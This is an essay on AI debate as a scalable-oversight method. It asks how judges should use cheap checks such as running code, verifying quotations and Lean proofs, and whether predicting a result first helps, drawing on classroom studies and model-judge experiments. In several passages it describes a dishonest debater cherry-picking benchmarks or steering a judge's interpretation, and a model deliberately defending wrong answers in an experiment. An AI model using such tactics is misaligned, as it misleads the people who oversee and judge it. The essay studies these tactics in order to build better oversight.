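It would be hard to stop a capable model from working out a check's result in advance. It can divide 90 by 1 without help, and it can often predict what a short program will do by reading it. Banning checks whose results a debater has already worked out would also exclude some of the best ones. In the ice-cube debate, the honest debater calls for the calculation because the answer is 90 and 90.

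However, a caller who knows the result can try ten benchmarks in private and call for the one that looks best. The judge then sees an impressive number without learning about the other nine. A scholar surveyed by Isch and colleagues said that a benefit of their project was having to agree at the outset on what a good study looked like, instead of arguing later about data that only one side had collected.

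A reasonable compromise is to let callers practise on different data. Ferrante and colleagues did this with two of their three recording methods, using a third of the data to refine their analysis and keeping the rest for the real test. In the benchmark debate, the caller could practise on last week's traffic, and the executor would then run the check on today's. This doesn't work for a calculation, which gives the same result every time. In that case, the rules could at least require the caller to declare any earlier runs. If the debaters run their code on the developer's computers, the developer could check the declaration against a log.

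Sometimes the honest debater won't know the result of a check, and that can be a good reason to request it. Beth Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. A rule that allowed only checks with a known result would stop an honest debater in this position from requesting a simulation or measurement that might show which side was right.

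### When should the judge predict, and who should see the prediction?

In the protocol above, the judge predicts the check's result after reading its wording but before the debaters argue about it, so the prediction reflects the judge's own first impression. But the judge may not understand the check well enough to make a sensible prediction. A wrong guess about an unfamiliar benchmark is weak evidence about the judge's intuition on the real question.

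If the judge predicts after hearing both sides, they learn more about the debaters from a failed prediction. Suppose the dishonest debater talks the judge into expecting 100 and 90 cubic centimetres. When the answer turns out to be 90 and 90, the judge knows whose argument led to the mistake. But a clever debater could also lead the judge to predict correctly and misinterpret the result. The dishonest debater in the benchmark debate might say, "The new version will be at least 5% faster, which will show that I'm right." The judge agrees, sees a 12% improvement, and becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

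Asking the judge for a prediction before and after the debate would show how much the arguments changed it. This takes longer, and judges may be reluctant to revise a figure they have just written down.

The case for showing the judge's prediction to the debaters before the result is weaker. The honest debater could respond to the judge's actual misunderstanding, but the dishonest debater could prepare an excuse to match the prediction. If the prediction stays sealed until the result appears, the honest debater can still respond to it in the explanation that follows. Even with sealed predictions, the debaters would probably learn to guess what judges usually predict after thousands of training debates.

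## Which claims can be checked cheaply within one debate?

The protocol only helps with disputes that contain something to check. For a good check, the debaters must expect different results but agree in advance on what each result would mean. A good check also needs a judge who doesn't already know the result, an executor everyone trusts, and few resources to run.

### One line of Python

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied how well weaker language models review code changes written by stronger ones. One example involves a database filter in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. The filter should accept only True and False. An AI agent wrote a change that rejects everything not in the list "(True, False)", and added a test for it. The change looks right but still accepts the number 1, because 1 equals True in Python.

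Suppose two debaters argue about whether this code change works. The honest debater, who says it doesn't, asks the executor to run the new code on the number 1 and see whether it raises an error. The check takes about a second, and many judges would wrongly predict an error.

If the debaters had not agreed on what each result would mean, the dishonest debater could wait until Django accepted 1 and then argue that it should, since 1 equals True. Barnes and colleagues had the same problem when the meaning of "the iceberg" shifted.

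Without a trusted executor, the judge can rely only on what the debaters say. Guo and colleagues gave reviewers a well-organised summary of each change, including possible problems that nobody had verified. With it, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty changes in a set of 32 submissions but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

Checks need to be quick and use little compute because a developer would run many thousands of debates in training and the judge has only a few minutes for each. The honest debater could ask to run Django's full test suite instead, but that would take much longer and the judge might struggle to interpret the output.

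A judge who knows that 1 equals True will predict the result correctly. The result is still evidence against the change, but the judge learns nothing about their own intuition from predicting it.

Finally, the dishonest debater might ask for a test with the word "maybe" instead of the number 1. Both debaters expect an error, so its appearance is no reason to side with either of them, even though it looks like a success for the change.

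### Running code

Running a program shows its output on a given input, and one bad output refutes a claim about all inputs. The slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), contain an invented example. One side claims to have an algorithm that reverses the "one-way" function Bitcoin relies on, and defends it with impressive-sounding nonsense about "centriphylation". The other side supplies a list of inputs and predicts that the code will fail or take more than an hour on at least one of them. Running the code on those inputs shows that it doesn't work, so the judge can decide the debate without understanding the jargon.

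Passing a check is usually much weaker evidence than failing one. Guo and colleagues had a language model write tests for code changes, and kept a test only if the old code failed it for the right reason. The change was faulty 82% of the time when the new code also failed, but correct only 30% of the time when the new code passed. About 30% of all submissions that changed any code were correct, so a pass gave almost no evidence that a change was correct. These figures are rough because they are based on at most about 20 cases.

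A program can also fail for reasons unrelated to the dispute, such as a missing file. In an early trial by Guo and colleagues, such an error led the reviewer to reject four out of five correct changes. The debaters should therefore list "the program did not run properly" as a separate result that counts for neither side.

The judge can sensibly predict the code's output for a particular input, or how likely the code is to pass a test. The debaters can still argue about whether the chosen inputs cover the cases that matter.

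### Calculations and simulations

A calculation establishes that a number follows from a formula and some inputs, but not that the formula fits the situation, as the ice-cube debate showed. Few judges can predict an exact figure, but most can give a range or say which of two quantities will be larger.

Some long calculations can be checked quickly. For example, the executor can use Freivalds' check to test whether two large matrices (tables of numbers) were multiplied correctly. It multiplies the claimed answer by a random column of 0s and 1s, multiplies the original matrices by the same column in turn, and compares the results. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so it would pass ten independent checks less than once in 1,000 attempts.

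A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. Suppose the debaters disagree about widening a road, and a traffic simulation shows the average journey falling from 30 minutes to 24. The simulation may assume that the faster road attracts no new drivers. A judge who predicted 29 minutes has learned how the simulation behaves, but perhaps nothing about the real road.

The executor can rerun the simulation with the disputed assumption changed. If the journey takes 29 minutes once extra drivers appear, the debate has narrowed to how many people would switch to driving, which traffic counts from similar roads might help estimate.

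*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which analyses how people could check an AI's claims, includes simulations with the same limitation. A language model played the person. Another model deliberately defended wrong answers to 198 science questions, and the simulated person accepted 18 of those answers. The paper acknowledges that these runs therefore do not estimate how reliably people would carry out checks.

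### Quotations

Quotation checks are the most established type of check in debate experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), AI debaters had to copy quotations word for word from a story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) automated the check with a program that looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge's instructions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included a warning against trusting unverified quotations. In the COVID-19 debates of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debaters also had to give the web address of each source.

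A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the source. If a story says "Only a fool would think that she was guilty", the program will verify the quotation "she was guilty". The source may also be wrong, or irrelevant to the question. So debaters still have to argue about what a quotation means and how far to trust it.

When a debater quotes the text, it would be better to ask the judge to predict what the surrounding sentences say than whether the quotation appears in the text. For example, a judge might expect the surrounding sentences to confirm that someone was guilty, then find that they contradict this. Predicting whether the quotation appears is not very useful, because a debater who has read the text will rarely invent a quotation that a program can check.

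It is unclear how much of debate's success in these experiments depends on quotations. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that quotations give the judge "some ground truth", and that a team at DeepMind got no positive results on tasks without a text to quote from. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* limits its conclusions to settings where the judge can verify intermediate steps.

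### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. This leaves very little doubt about the formal statement, but the formal statement may differ from the claim the debaters are arguing about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check their main theorem for debates in which human judgment is noisy. The version they checked differs slightly from the one in the paper in how it gets its random numbers and in its constants. They tell readers to trust the constants in the Lean version if in doubt.

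Asking the judge to predict a simple consequence of the formal definitions may be more informative than asking whether Lean will accept a proof, because a capable debater will have tried the proof beforehand. For example, many people would expect Lean to reject the statement that 1 divided by 0 equals 0, but Lean accepts it by convention. A judge who gets this wrong has a good reason to ask what else in the formal statement has an unexpected meaning.

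### A result that nobody can explain

A check can settle a question without explaining the answer. Barnes and colleagues tried a puzzle about a slinky, a coiled spring toy, where videos showed what the toy does but nobody could easily say why. They decided to avoid such questions because they did not expect debate to work when a debater could only point to evidence.

How much such a result should count depends on the question. If the debaters disagree about what a slinky does, a trustworthy video should settle the question even if nobody can explain what it shows. If they disagree about why the slinky does it, the video only rules out explanations that predict different behavior.

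An unexplained result should count for less, but still something, if the question is about a slightly different case. For example, when someone lets go of the top of a hanging slinky, the bottom stays in mid-air until the rest of the spring collapses onto it. A judge who has only watched a video of this may not know whether the same would happen with a weight attached to the bottom. The explanation is that the stretched spring pulls up on the bottom coil just enough to hold it, and this pull doesn't change until the collapse arrives. The same is true with a weight attached, so the weight stays in mid-air too.

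This is a reason to let debaters explain a result after the check, as the protocol does. But it would be a mistake to ignore a result just because the honest debater can't explain it, since that would reward whichever side tells the better story.

### Narrowing a long computation to one step

Some claims are too large to check directly but contain a small step that would settle the dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how two debaters can find it. Suppose a program takes a million steps, and Alice says it outputs 1 while Bob says it outputs 0. Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, one of the halves must contain a mistake, and Bob chooses which half to examine. After about 20 rounds of this, only one step is left for the judge to check.

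This resembles the prime-counting game. In the original theory, the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing power, but here they need only somewhat more computation than it takes to solve the problem directly, and they win even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge.

Some steps may call for human judgment. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks people. Alice wins if the proportion who say the study has a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

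The number of people needed does not grow with the length of the review, but it could still be very large. It depends on K, which measures how much small errors in individual judgments can change the final answer. With K = 1, the formula in the paper allows Alice to be wrong by only 1/600, and testing for an error that small requires about 20 million judgments. Researchers seldom try to keep such constants small in a proof, so a practical version might need far fewer.

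The method has other demanding assumptions:

- A person could, given enough time, verify the whole argument by going through every step.
- The debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
- Small errors do not add up to a wrong final answer.

The theory also takes human judgment as the standard of correctness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe systematic bias in people's judgments as an open problem in their slides. A check could help with a step that most people get wrong, as long as code, calculation or measurement can settle it. The debaters must also be able to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with arguments in which neither debater can.

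### When people carry out the checks

If a person executes the check, a false claim can pass because the check misses the error even when executed correctly, or because the person makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* quantifies both risks. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and *c* the lowest probability that the person executes the check correctly. In the worst case, every incorrectly executed check lets the claim through, so a false claim passes with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

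The paper's main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, a single check has a 99% chance of missing it. If the organiser also makes a mistake in 10% of checks, the chance that the bad schedule passes rises to 99.1%. The organiser would need more than 300 passed checks in a row to reduce the risk of accepting it to 5%. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and would miss the conflict only 1% of the time if the mistakes are independent.

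In a debate, one check may be enough to show that a schedule has a conflict. The honest debater can point out that the schedule has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, and the organiser only has to compare those two lines. Letting an informed opponent choose the check is a large advantage here, but only if the opponent has found the conflict.

Several easy checks can also catch wrong answers more reliably than one difficult check. In another of the paper's examples, a person who multiplies two matrices directly has up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong answer, compared with 3.3% for a person who does five Freivalds checks. But the five checks are also more likely to reject a correct answer (up to 8.9% against 6.2%), because each check is another chance for an error. These percentages are based on assumed values for human reliability, not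 measured ones.

### What it costs to check research claims

The costs are easier to measure when software carries out the checks. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, tested an AI system that reviews research papers by searching the literature, examining derivations and running the code behind the results. Of the 300 papers in the test, 28 had code available. Most of these never produced a usable result:

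| Stage reached | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code available | 28 |
| Software and data ready to run | 19 |
| At least one experiment finished | 14 |
| The relevant figure recovered | 11 |
| The experiment matched the paper's claim | 8 |

The last stage matters because a program can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. Yue and colleagues counted a result only if the data, the measure of success and the model matched those in the claim. The system could fix problems such as wrong file paths but was not allowed to change the experiment. These repairs raised the number of usable experiments from 24 to 36 out of 56.

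The average cost was $14.40 per paper with a finished experiment, including $10.30 for computing. At that price, running the code of one such paper in each of 10,000 training debates would cost about $100,000 in computing alone. A large AI company could afford this, but the judge would have to wait, because reviewing each paper could take up to an hour.

Among the 28 papers with code, being able to run experiments modestly reduced the share of problematic claims that the system wrongly endorsed, from 8.0% to 6.5%.

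One of the papers describes a program that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. Yue and colleagues' system ran the program twice on the same scene, once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district". Both times, the program passed exactly the same description to the part that draws the scene. This would make a good check in a debate because the judge can easily predict whether the descriptions will differ, and identical descriptions are strong evidence that the instructions have little effect.

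A second check on the paper gave a less clear result. The paper reported an image quality score of 368.72, where lower is better, but two new runs gave 392.46 and 390.18. The system could not explain the gap and marked the claim as questionable rather than false. In a debate, this would be a partial check, and the debaters would have to argue about whether the gap came from the method or from how the system ran it.

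### Claims that resist checking

Questions about values are the hardest to check. Suppose a city is choosing between a library and a playground. A check can establish what each would cost or how many people visit similar places, but not how much a quiet place to read matters compared with a place to play. A survey would show what people say they want. In Michael's view, that can differ from what they really want, which can in turn differ from what they would want after careful thought. He argued that nobody knows how to get a reliable training signal for the last of these. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* excludes preferences and contested judgments from its guarantees.

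Distant forecasts are difficult to check within a debate because the result arrives too late. If two debaters disagree about sea levels in 2100, the executor can give a climate model only the data available in 1990 and see how well it predicts the years since. The judge can make a sensible prediction about this test. But a model that did well over a few decades may miss something that becomes important later, so the test is only a partial check.

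In a debate about what caused a single past event, the debaters can check dates, documents and comparisons with similar events, but nobody can rerun history to test the cause itself. For example, historians can verify that Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia almost four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. This timing rules out some accounts of how the First World War began, but it cannot show whether the war would have begun without the assassination.

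Claims that rest on many small pieces of evidence are sometimes easier to check than they look. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do, and lists those papers. If the real proportion is no more than half, then at least a quarter of the papers on her list are incorrect or don't support the claim. Checking one random paper from the list therefore has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie, and checking ten has at least about a 94% chance.

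But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and a random check has only a 2% chance of finding it. Under the paper's rules, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too much on every piece being right. This makes sense when the evidence involves human judgment, since some of 50 such judgments are likely to be wrong. The disadvantage is that some true claims are this close, and an honest debater would have to defend them another way.

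## Does predicting first change what people take from a result?

Asking the judge to predict a check's result before seeing it takes time, which is worthwhile only if the judge then treats the result differently. Experiments with students suggest that predicting a result helps people remember it, and perhaps understand it. But other experiments suggest that people are more inclined to reject new information when they have their own earlier estimate in front of them.

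### Predicting a physics demonstration

Teachers call the classroom version predict-observe-explain. The teacher describes a demonstration, and the students write down what they think will happen, watch the demonstration, and then try to explain what they saw.

Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom demonstrations*, tested how much predicting adds to a demonstration. Their 133 students were taking introductory physics at Harvard as preparation for medical school, and met weekly in sections of 15 to 20. For each of seven weekly demonstrations, some sections watched and heard the explanation, while others spent a few minutes choosing a prediction from a list before watching and hearing the explanation. Other sections wrote a prediction, watched, and discussed the result with classmates before hearing the explanation. The remaining sections saw no demonstration. The team rotated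 the formats among the sections, so the same students experienced each format in different weeks. The team counted students who missed a class as having seen no demonstration.

At the end of the semester, 122 students answered questions about the same seven situations, without any reminder that they had seen them in class.

| | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
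| No demonstration | 61% | 22% | 0 minutes |
| Watched only | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Just watching did almost nothing for students' explanations. Predicting took only two more minutes and came with better answers on both measures.

For debate, the important comparison is between predicting and just watching, but Crouch and colleagues tested each format only against no demonstration. A simple comparison of the predicting and watching groups gives p-values of about 0.12 for outcomes and 0.18 for explanations, so either difference could be due to chance. A later talk by the same team, *Classroom Demonstrations* (Crouch, Fagen and colleagues, 2006), reported a larger gap in the same direction for three demonstrations from a set developed for this kind of teaching. Students who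 predicted gave a correct explanation 58% of the time, compared with 42% for those who just watched, though these groups gave only 31 and 41 answers.

Only 26% of the predictions these students made from the list were correct, so most of them started out wrong, like the judges the prediction step is meant for. But by the end of the semester, even students who had missed a demonstration gave the right outcome 61% of the time, so the rest of the course probably taught them more than the demonstrations did.

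### Misremembering what happened

Predicting first may help partly because it makes students more likely to see the demonstration correctly. In *Role of physics lecture demonstrations in conceptual learning*, Miller, Lasry and colleagues (2013) asked students at two large universities what they had seen, straight after a demonstration and several weeks later. About one report in five did not match what had happened. Students were roughly 20% more likely to observe the demonstration correctly if they had predicted the outcome first, even when their prediction was wrong.

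People can also misremember a demonstration as confirming their mistaken belief. In one of the Harvard demonstrations, the instructor moved a metal block from the middle of a plank resting on two scales to one end, so the scale at that end showed more weight. One student later wrote, "As demonstrated in lecture, both scales will read 10N". In *Using math in physics* (2023), a physics teacher recalls a student named Calvin who complained that a previous professor's demonstrations only confirmed what everyone already knew. His example was a race between two balls, one on a straight track and one on a track with a dip. He remembered a tie, but the ball on the dipped track wins.

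This should be less of a problem in debates, because a judge who sees "90 and 90" on a screen next to a prediction of "100 and 90" can hardly misread the result. If predicting helps students mainly by making them watch more carefully, it will help judges less.

### Remembering the result but keeping the old explanation

A failed prediction doesn't always change someone's mind. In a chemistry course at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the instructor connected a glass bulb with the air pumped out to a sealed flask of water below it. About two thirds of the students expected at least some of the water to rise when the valve opened. The water stayed where it was. Water rises into a vacuum from an open container because the atmosphere pushes it, not because the vacuum pulls it, and here the rigid, sealed flask kept the atmosphere out.

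Zimrot and Ashkenazi (2007), in *Interactive lecture demonstrations*, interviewed 12 of the students during the semester. One thought the water had stayed down and remembered being amazed, but still said that "the vacuum pulls", combining the new idea about atmospheric pressure with the old one about suction. Another had forgotten the result. When the interviewer explained that the water had not risen, the student suggested that liquids might behave differently from gases.

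Zimrot and Ashkenazi also compared two years of the course. In 2003, 141 students predicted and discussed demonstrations all semester. In 2002, 115 students did so for the first half and then only watched. An unannounced test at the end asked what happened in one demonstration on each topic, and why. The answers on topics from the second half were as follows:

| | Predicted and discussed | Only watched |
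|---|---|---|
| Right result, right explanation | 52.8% | 38.3% |
| Right result, wrong explanation | 12.8% | 9.9% |
| Wrong result | 34.4% | 51.8% |

The students who predicted and discussed did much better overall. But in both years, about 80% of the answers with the right result also had the right explanation. So the advantage came almost entirely from more students getting the result right, which a judge who can already see the result doesn't need help with. This evidence is not conclusive, because the additional students who got the result right might otherwise have struggled to explain it. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of predicting from that of discussing.

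Zimrot and Ashkenazi cite earlier work by Chinn and Brewer on how students respond to evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Some never notice it. Others reject it, doubt it, call it irrelevant, expect to explain it later, reinterpret it, or make a small change to their theory. Only some adopt a new theory. A recorded prediction makes a conflict hard for a judge to miss, but the judge can still avoid adopting a new theory in any of the other ways.

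### Surprising statistics

Classroom tests usually come weeks after the demonstration, but a judge has to decide within minutes. Michael Ranney of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues have studied what people do immediately after a bad estimate. Participants estimate a social statistic and say what they would like it to be. They then see the true figure and state their preference again.

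Garcia de Osuna, Ranney and Nelson (2004), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Effects of Surprise*, asked 92 students to estimate the number of legal abortions in the United States per million live births. The median estimate was 5,000, and the true figure was 335,000. Each student had also given a range within which the answer would not surprise them. On average, they were 74% confident that the true figure would fall in their range, but it did for only 21% of them.

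Many of the students changed their views immediately. Of the 32 who had wanted the abortion rate to stay about the same, 14 now wanted it to fall and 7 wanted it to rise. But of the roughly one third of all students who had wanted no abortions at all, 84% still did. Students whose range had missed the true figure tended to change their position more (a correlation of 0.4).

People who saw the same surprising number changed their preferences in opposite directions. That is understandable for abortion, where preferences depend on values, but it suggests a problem for debate too. Surprise can make a judge more willing to change their opinion without showing which way to change it, and both debaters will try to influence that choice.

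*Policy Shift Through Numerically-Driven Inferencing* (Munnich, Ranney and colleagues, 2003) uses a stricter standard for a change of position. Suppose someone estimates a rate at 10,000 and wants it to be 5,000. If they learn that it is 335,000 and now want 167,500, they still want to halve the rate, so their position hasn't changed. By this standard, the 130 students in the study changed position on three of the four questions. The exception was the number of abortions per million women of childbearing age, where the median estimate was 10,000 and the true figure only 20,000. The students found this figure less surprising than the number of abortions per million births.

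Neither study had a group that saw the true figure without estimating it first, so the studies show that people respond to surprising numbers, but not that writing down an estimate makes them respond more.

Surprise may also help people remember. In *Surprise, Surprise* (Munnich, Ranney and Song, 2007), 95 eighth-graders each estimated eight statistics before seeing the true figures. The statistics came from a list of 16 that included voter registration and the price of a Toyota Camry. The students tried to recall the true figures either 8 days or 12 weeks later. The more a figure had surprised them, the more their recall improved on their first estimate. Part of this link probably comes from the measure itself, since a very bad first estimate causes more surprise and leaves more room for improvement. For 10 of the 16 statistics, the figures students recalled were on average less accurate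 than their first estimates. Munnich and colleagues suspect that many students had forgotten the less surprising figures and were guessing again with less effort.

The 2007 paper reports the link between surprise and recall at both delays, but according to a later review by two of its authors, the link held only over eight days. Either period would be long enough for the link to matter to a judge who hears several debates in a week, but it matters little for a single verdict.

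### Thinking one knew it all along

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning a result, that one would have expected it. A judge in the ice-cube debate, for example, might believe this after learning that the two volumes are equal. Munnich and Ranney's review *Learning From Surprise* (2019) describes three sources of the bias. People remember selectively, they mistake a result that is easy to understand for one that was easy to predict, and they want to avoid blame and to see the world as orderly.

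In one relevant experiment, participants learned that the United States had 145 traffic deaths per million residents in 2005. One group estimated the rate for 2010 and gave reasons. Most thought it had risen, often blaming drunk drivers and mobile phones, but it had fallen to 106. The typical person in this group was "very surprised", while the typical person in another group, who saw the 2010 figure without estimating it, was only "slightly surprised". This is fairly direct evidence that predicting first preserves surprise, although the first group also had to think of reasons, and being surprised is not the same as reaching a better conclusion.

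The reasons may matter as much as the prediction. In another study that Munnich and Ranney discuss, neuropsychologists who read a case history and learned the diagnosis overestimated how likely they would have been to get it right. The bias shrank considerably, but did not disappear, when they had to give one reason for each of three possible diagnoses. In a debate, the judge could write a short reason for each possible result of the check, not only the one they expect. More reasons are not necessarily better. In an experiment about a 19th-century war, people asked for two reasons why one side might have won rated that outcome as more likely than other participants did, while those asked for ten rated it as less likely, apparently because they found the task hard.

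A written record also keeps judges from misremembering their predictions. In *Information Uptake*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, Schweickart (2015) describes an experiment in which 176 students estimated various quantities, saw another student's estimates, and later tried to recall their own. Students who had used the other student's estimate tended to remember their first estimate as closer to it than it had been, while those who had rejected it did not. So judges who change their minds may need a record most. But a record cannot stop judges from thinking that they nearly wrote down the right answer.

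Reducing hindsight bias also carries a risk. Munnich and Ranney warn that beginners may overreact to a surprising result because they know too little to recognise an unusual case. In one study, experienced doctors showed no hindsight bias when the diagnosis was a rare disease, because they knew they would not have thought of it. A debate judge is usually closer to a beginner than to these doctors, and could overreact to a result like the misleading benchmark in the earlier example.

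### Seeing one's own earlier estimate

Schweickart's thesis also contains the strongest evidence against the prediction step. It starts from earlier research on advice, which found that when people make an estimate and then see someone else's, they move on average about 30% of the way towards it. Few people move by that amount. In about 35% of cases they ignore the advice, and in many others they adopt it or settle on a number halfway between. They are more willing to average two estimates when both come from other people. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for anyone else's.

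In one of Schweickart's experiments, 180 students estimated the populations of 50 countries, saw the correct figures for ten of them, and then estimated all 50 again. The students believed that the figures were another student's estimates. Half of the students could see their own first estimate while revising it. Their odds of rejecting a new figure instead of adopting it were about 6.5 times as high as the other students' odds, and their final estimates for the ten countries were less accurate.

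A follow-up with 224 students varied what was on the screen while they revised their estimates:

| On the screen | Adopted the new figure | Kept their first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New figure only | 24.6% | 7.3% |
| Neither | 15.5% | 8.2% |
| Both | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| First estimate only | 8.1% | 29.5% |

Most of the other answers fell between the first estimate and the new figure.

Rejecting the figures also stopped students from learning anything more general. In both experiments, most students used the ten figures to improve their estimates for countries they had no information about. The roughly 7% who rejected at least half of the figures did not improve those estimates.

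These experiments show that having a first estimate in view makes people stubborn, but not that recording one does, since all of the students had recorded one. The effect is still a problem for the protocol described earlier, in which the executor displays the result next to everyone's predictions.

The risk that predicting first will lead a judge to reject the result depends on how much the judge trusts that result. Students have good reason to be wary of another student's guess about a country's population. In Schweickart's first experiment, some students were told that the figures came from an almanac. Very few students rejected the figures, but none could see their first estimates while revising. None of the experiments showed people an almanac figure alongside their own estimate, which would be the closest match to a trusted check.

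A judge is more likely to accept the result of a division and keep their opinion on the debated question than to insist that the executor got the division wrong. One possible remedy is to show the judge their prediction next to the result, so that they cannot deny having made it, but hide the probabilities they first gave to each answer while they choose new ones. Nobody seems to have tested this. Asking the judge for a reason for each possible result might also help, since writing reasons only for the expected result may make them more attached to it.

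### How much of this applies to a judge?

A teacher chooses a demonstration because a common misconception leads to the wrong prediction, then explains the correct idea. Students who decide that their intuition was wrong and trust the explanation will nearly always be right. A debater chooses a check in order to win, and the judge then hears two explanations. A judge who reacts to a wrong prediction as the students do could end up believing a dishonest debater who has picked a surprising but uninformative check. The student who thought that vacuums pull would also find it much easier to keep that belief if an expert were arguing that the flask was a special case.

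The source of the prediction probably matters too. *Seeing the real world* (Smith and Holmes, 2017) compares demonstrations with lab exercises in which students confirm something they have already learned. Students make predictions in these exercises too, but earlier studies found that the exercises added nothing measurable to their understanding of physics. One of several reasons Smith and Holmes suggest is that students calculate the prediction from a textbook equation, so they may never confront their own ideas. A judge who predicts by repeating a debater's argument is in a similar position. This supports asking for the prediction before the debaters argue about the check, though Smith and Holmes note that researchers haven't established how much timing matters in the classroom.

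The judge's task is easier than the students' in one respect, because the judge only has to choose between two answers, not master buoyancy or remember anything a month later. With a deciding check, a judge can keep a wrong explanation and still reach the right verdict. For example, the student who believed that vacuums pull could see the water stay put and correctly decide a debate about whether it would rise. With a partial check, the judge needs to understand why the result favours one answer, and the evidence for predicting first is weakest here. Even with honest demonstrations and a teacher to explain them, the Harvard students who predicted first gave a correct explanation only 30% of the time. A judge who has only a couple of minutes and faces a debater trying to explain the result away may well do worse.

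## Would the prediction step help a language-model judge?

A developer who needs verdicts on thousands of debates will probably use language models as judges, and the classroom evidence may not apply to them. A student may remember a wrong prediction a week later, but a language model retains nothing from one debate to the next unless the developer trains it on the outcome or puts a record of it in the prompt. Within a debate, the model reads its own prediction before giving its verdict, so a wrong prediction could mislead it. Some models also summarise a debater's statement as testimony even when they could check it.

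### Judges that check and judges that summarise

The best evidence on whether model judges check what they read comes from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's short account of the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the proposer, answered a question. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer, and both argued their case before a weaker model, which judged whether the answer was right. Consultancy had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, which makes consultancy a stronger alternative to debate here than usual.

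The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer but could not run code. The team scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right answers and how well they identify wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

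| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
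| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate was clearly better in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. With the Gemini models, for example, wrong approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%. The other two pairings showed no gain, though the study could have missed a gain of three to five points. Debate's 14-point lead with the larger Qwen models was also sensitive to the judge's instructions, falling to 7.3 points when they were simpler.

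Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the successful pairings and failed in the others. The critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge verified what the critic said. The last two columns of the table show how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict. These figures are approximate because another model, Claude Opus, labelled the transcripts, and nobody has compared its labels with a person's.

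The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so we cannot tell which one matters more. If the critic knows no more than the judge, persuading the judge to check more carefully may achieve little. There is some evidence that the critic's advantage matters. When the team replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the same model as the debaters, debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did almost as well without a critic.

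### Two programs and two judges

One of the programming problems is to build a tree, a set of points that branch out from a single root. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to a requested total. The total is smallest when all the other points attach directly to the root. With three points, that gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than the number of points, so it would accept an impossible request for three points and a total of 3.

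Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, filled in a table of ticks, and approved the program. It never tried an input that would expose the mistake.

The judge read a critic's argument that the program's lower limit was wrong. It worked out the limit itself, traced the program with three points and a total of 3, and found that the program would build a tree with a total of 5. It then rejected the program, which had passed only 4 of 10 hidden tests. In the full paper, the judge came up with this input itself, but in the shorter account the critic had already supplied a failing case. In both accounts, the judge ran a test that it had not tried when working alone.

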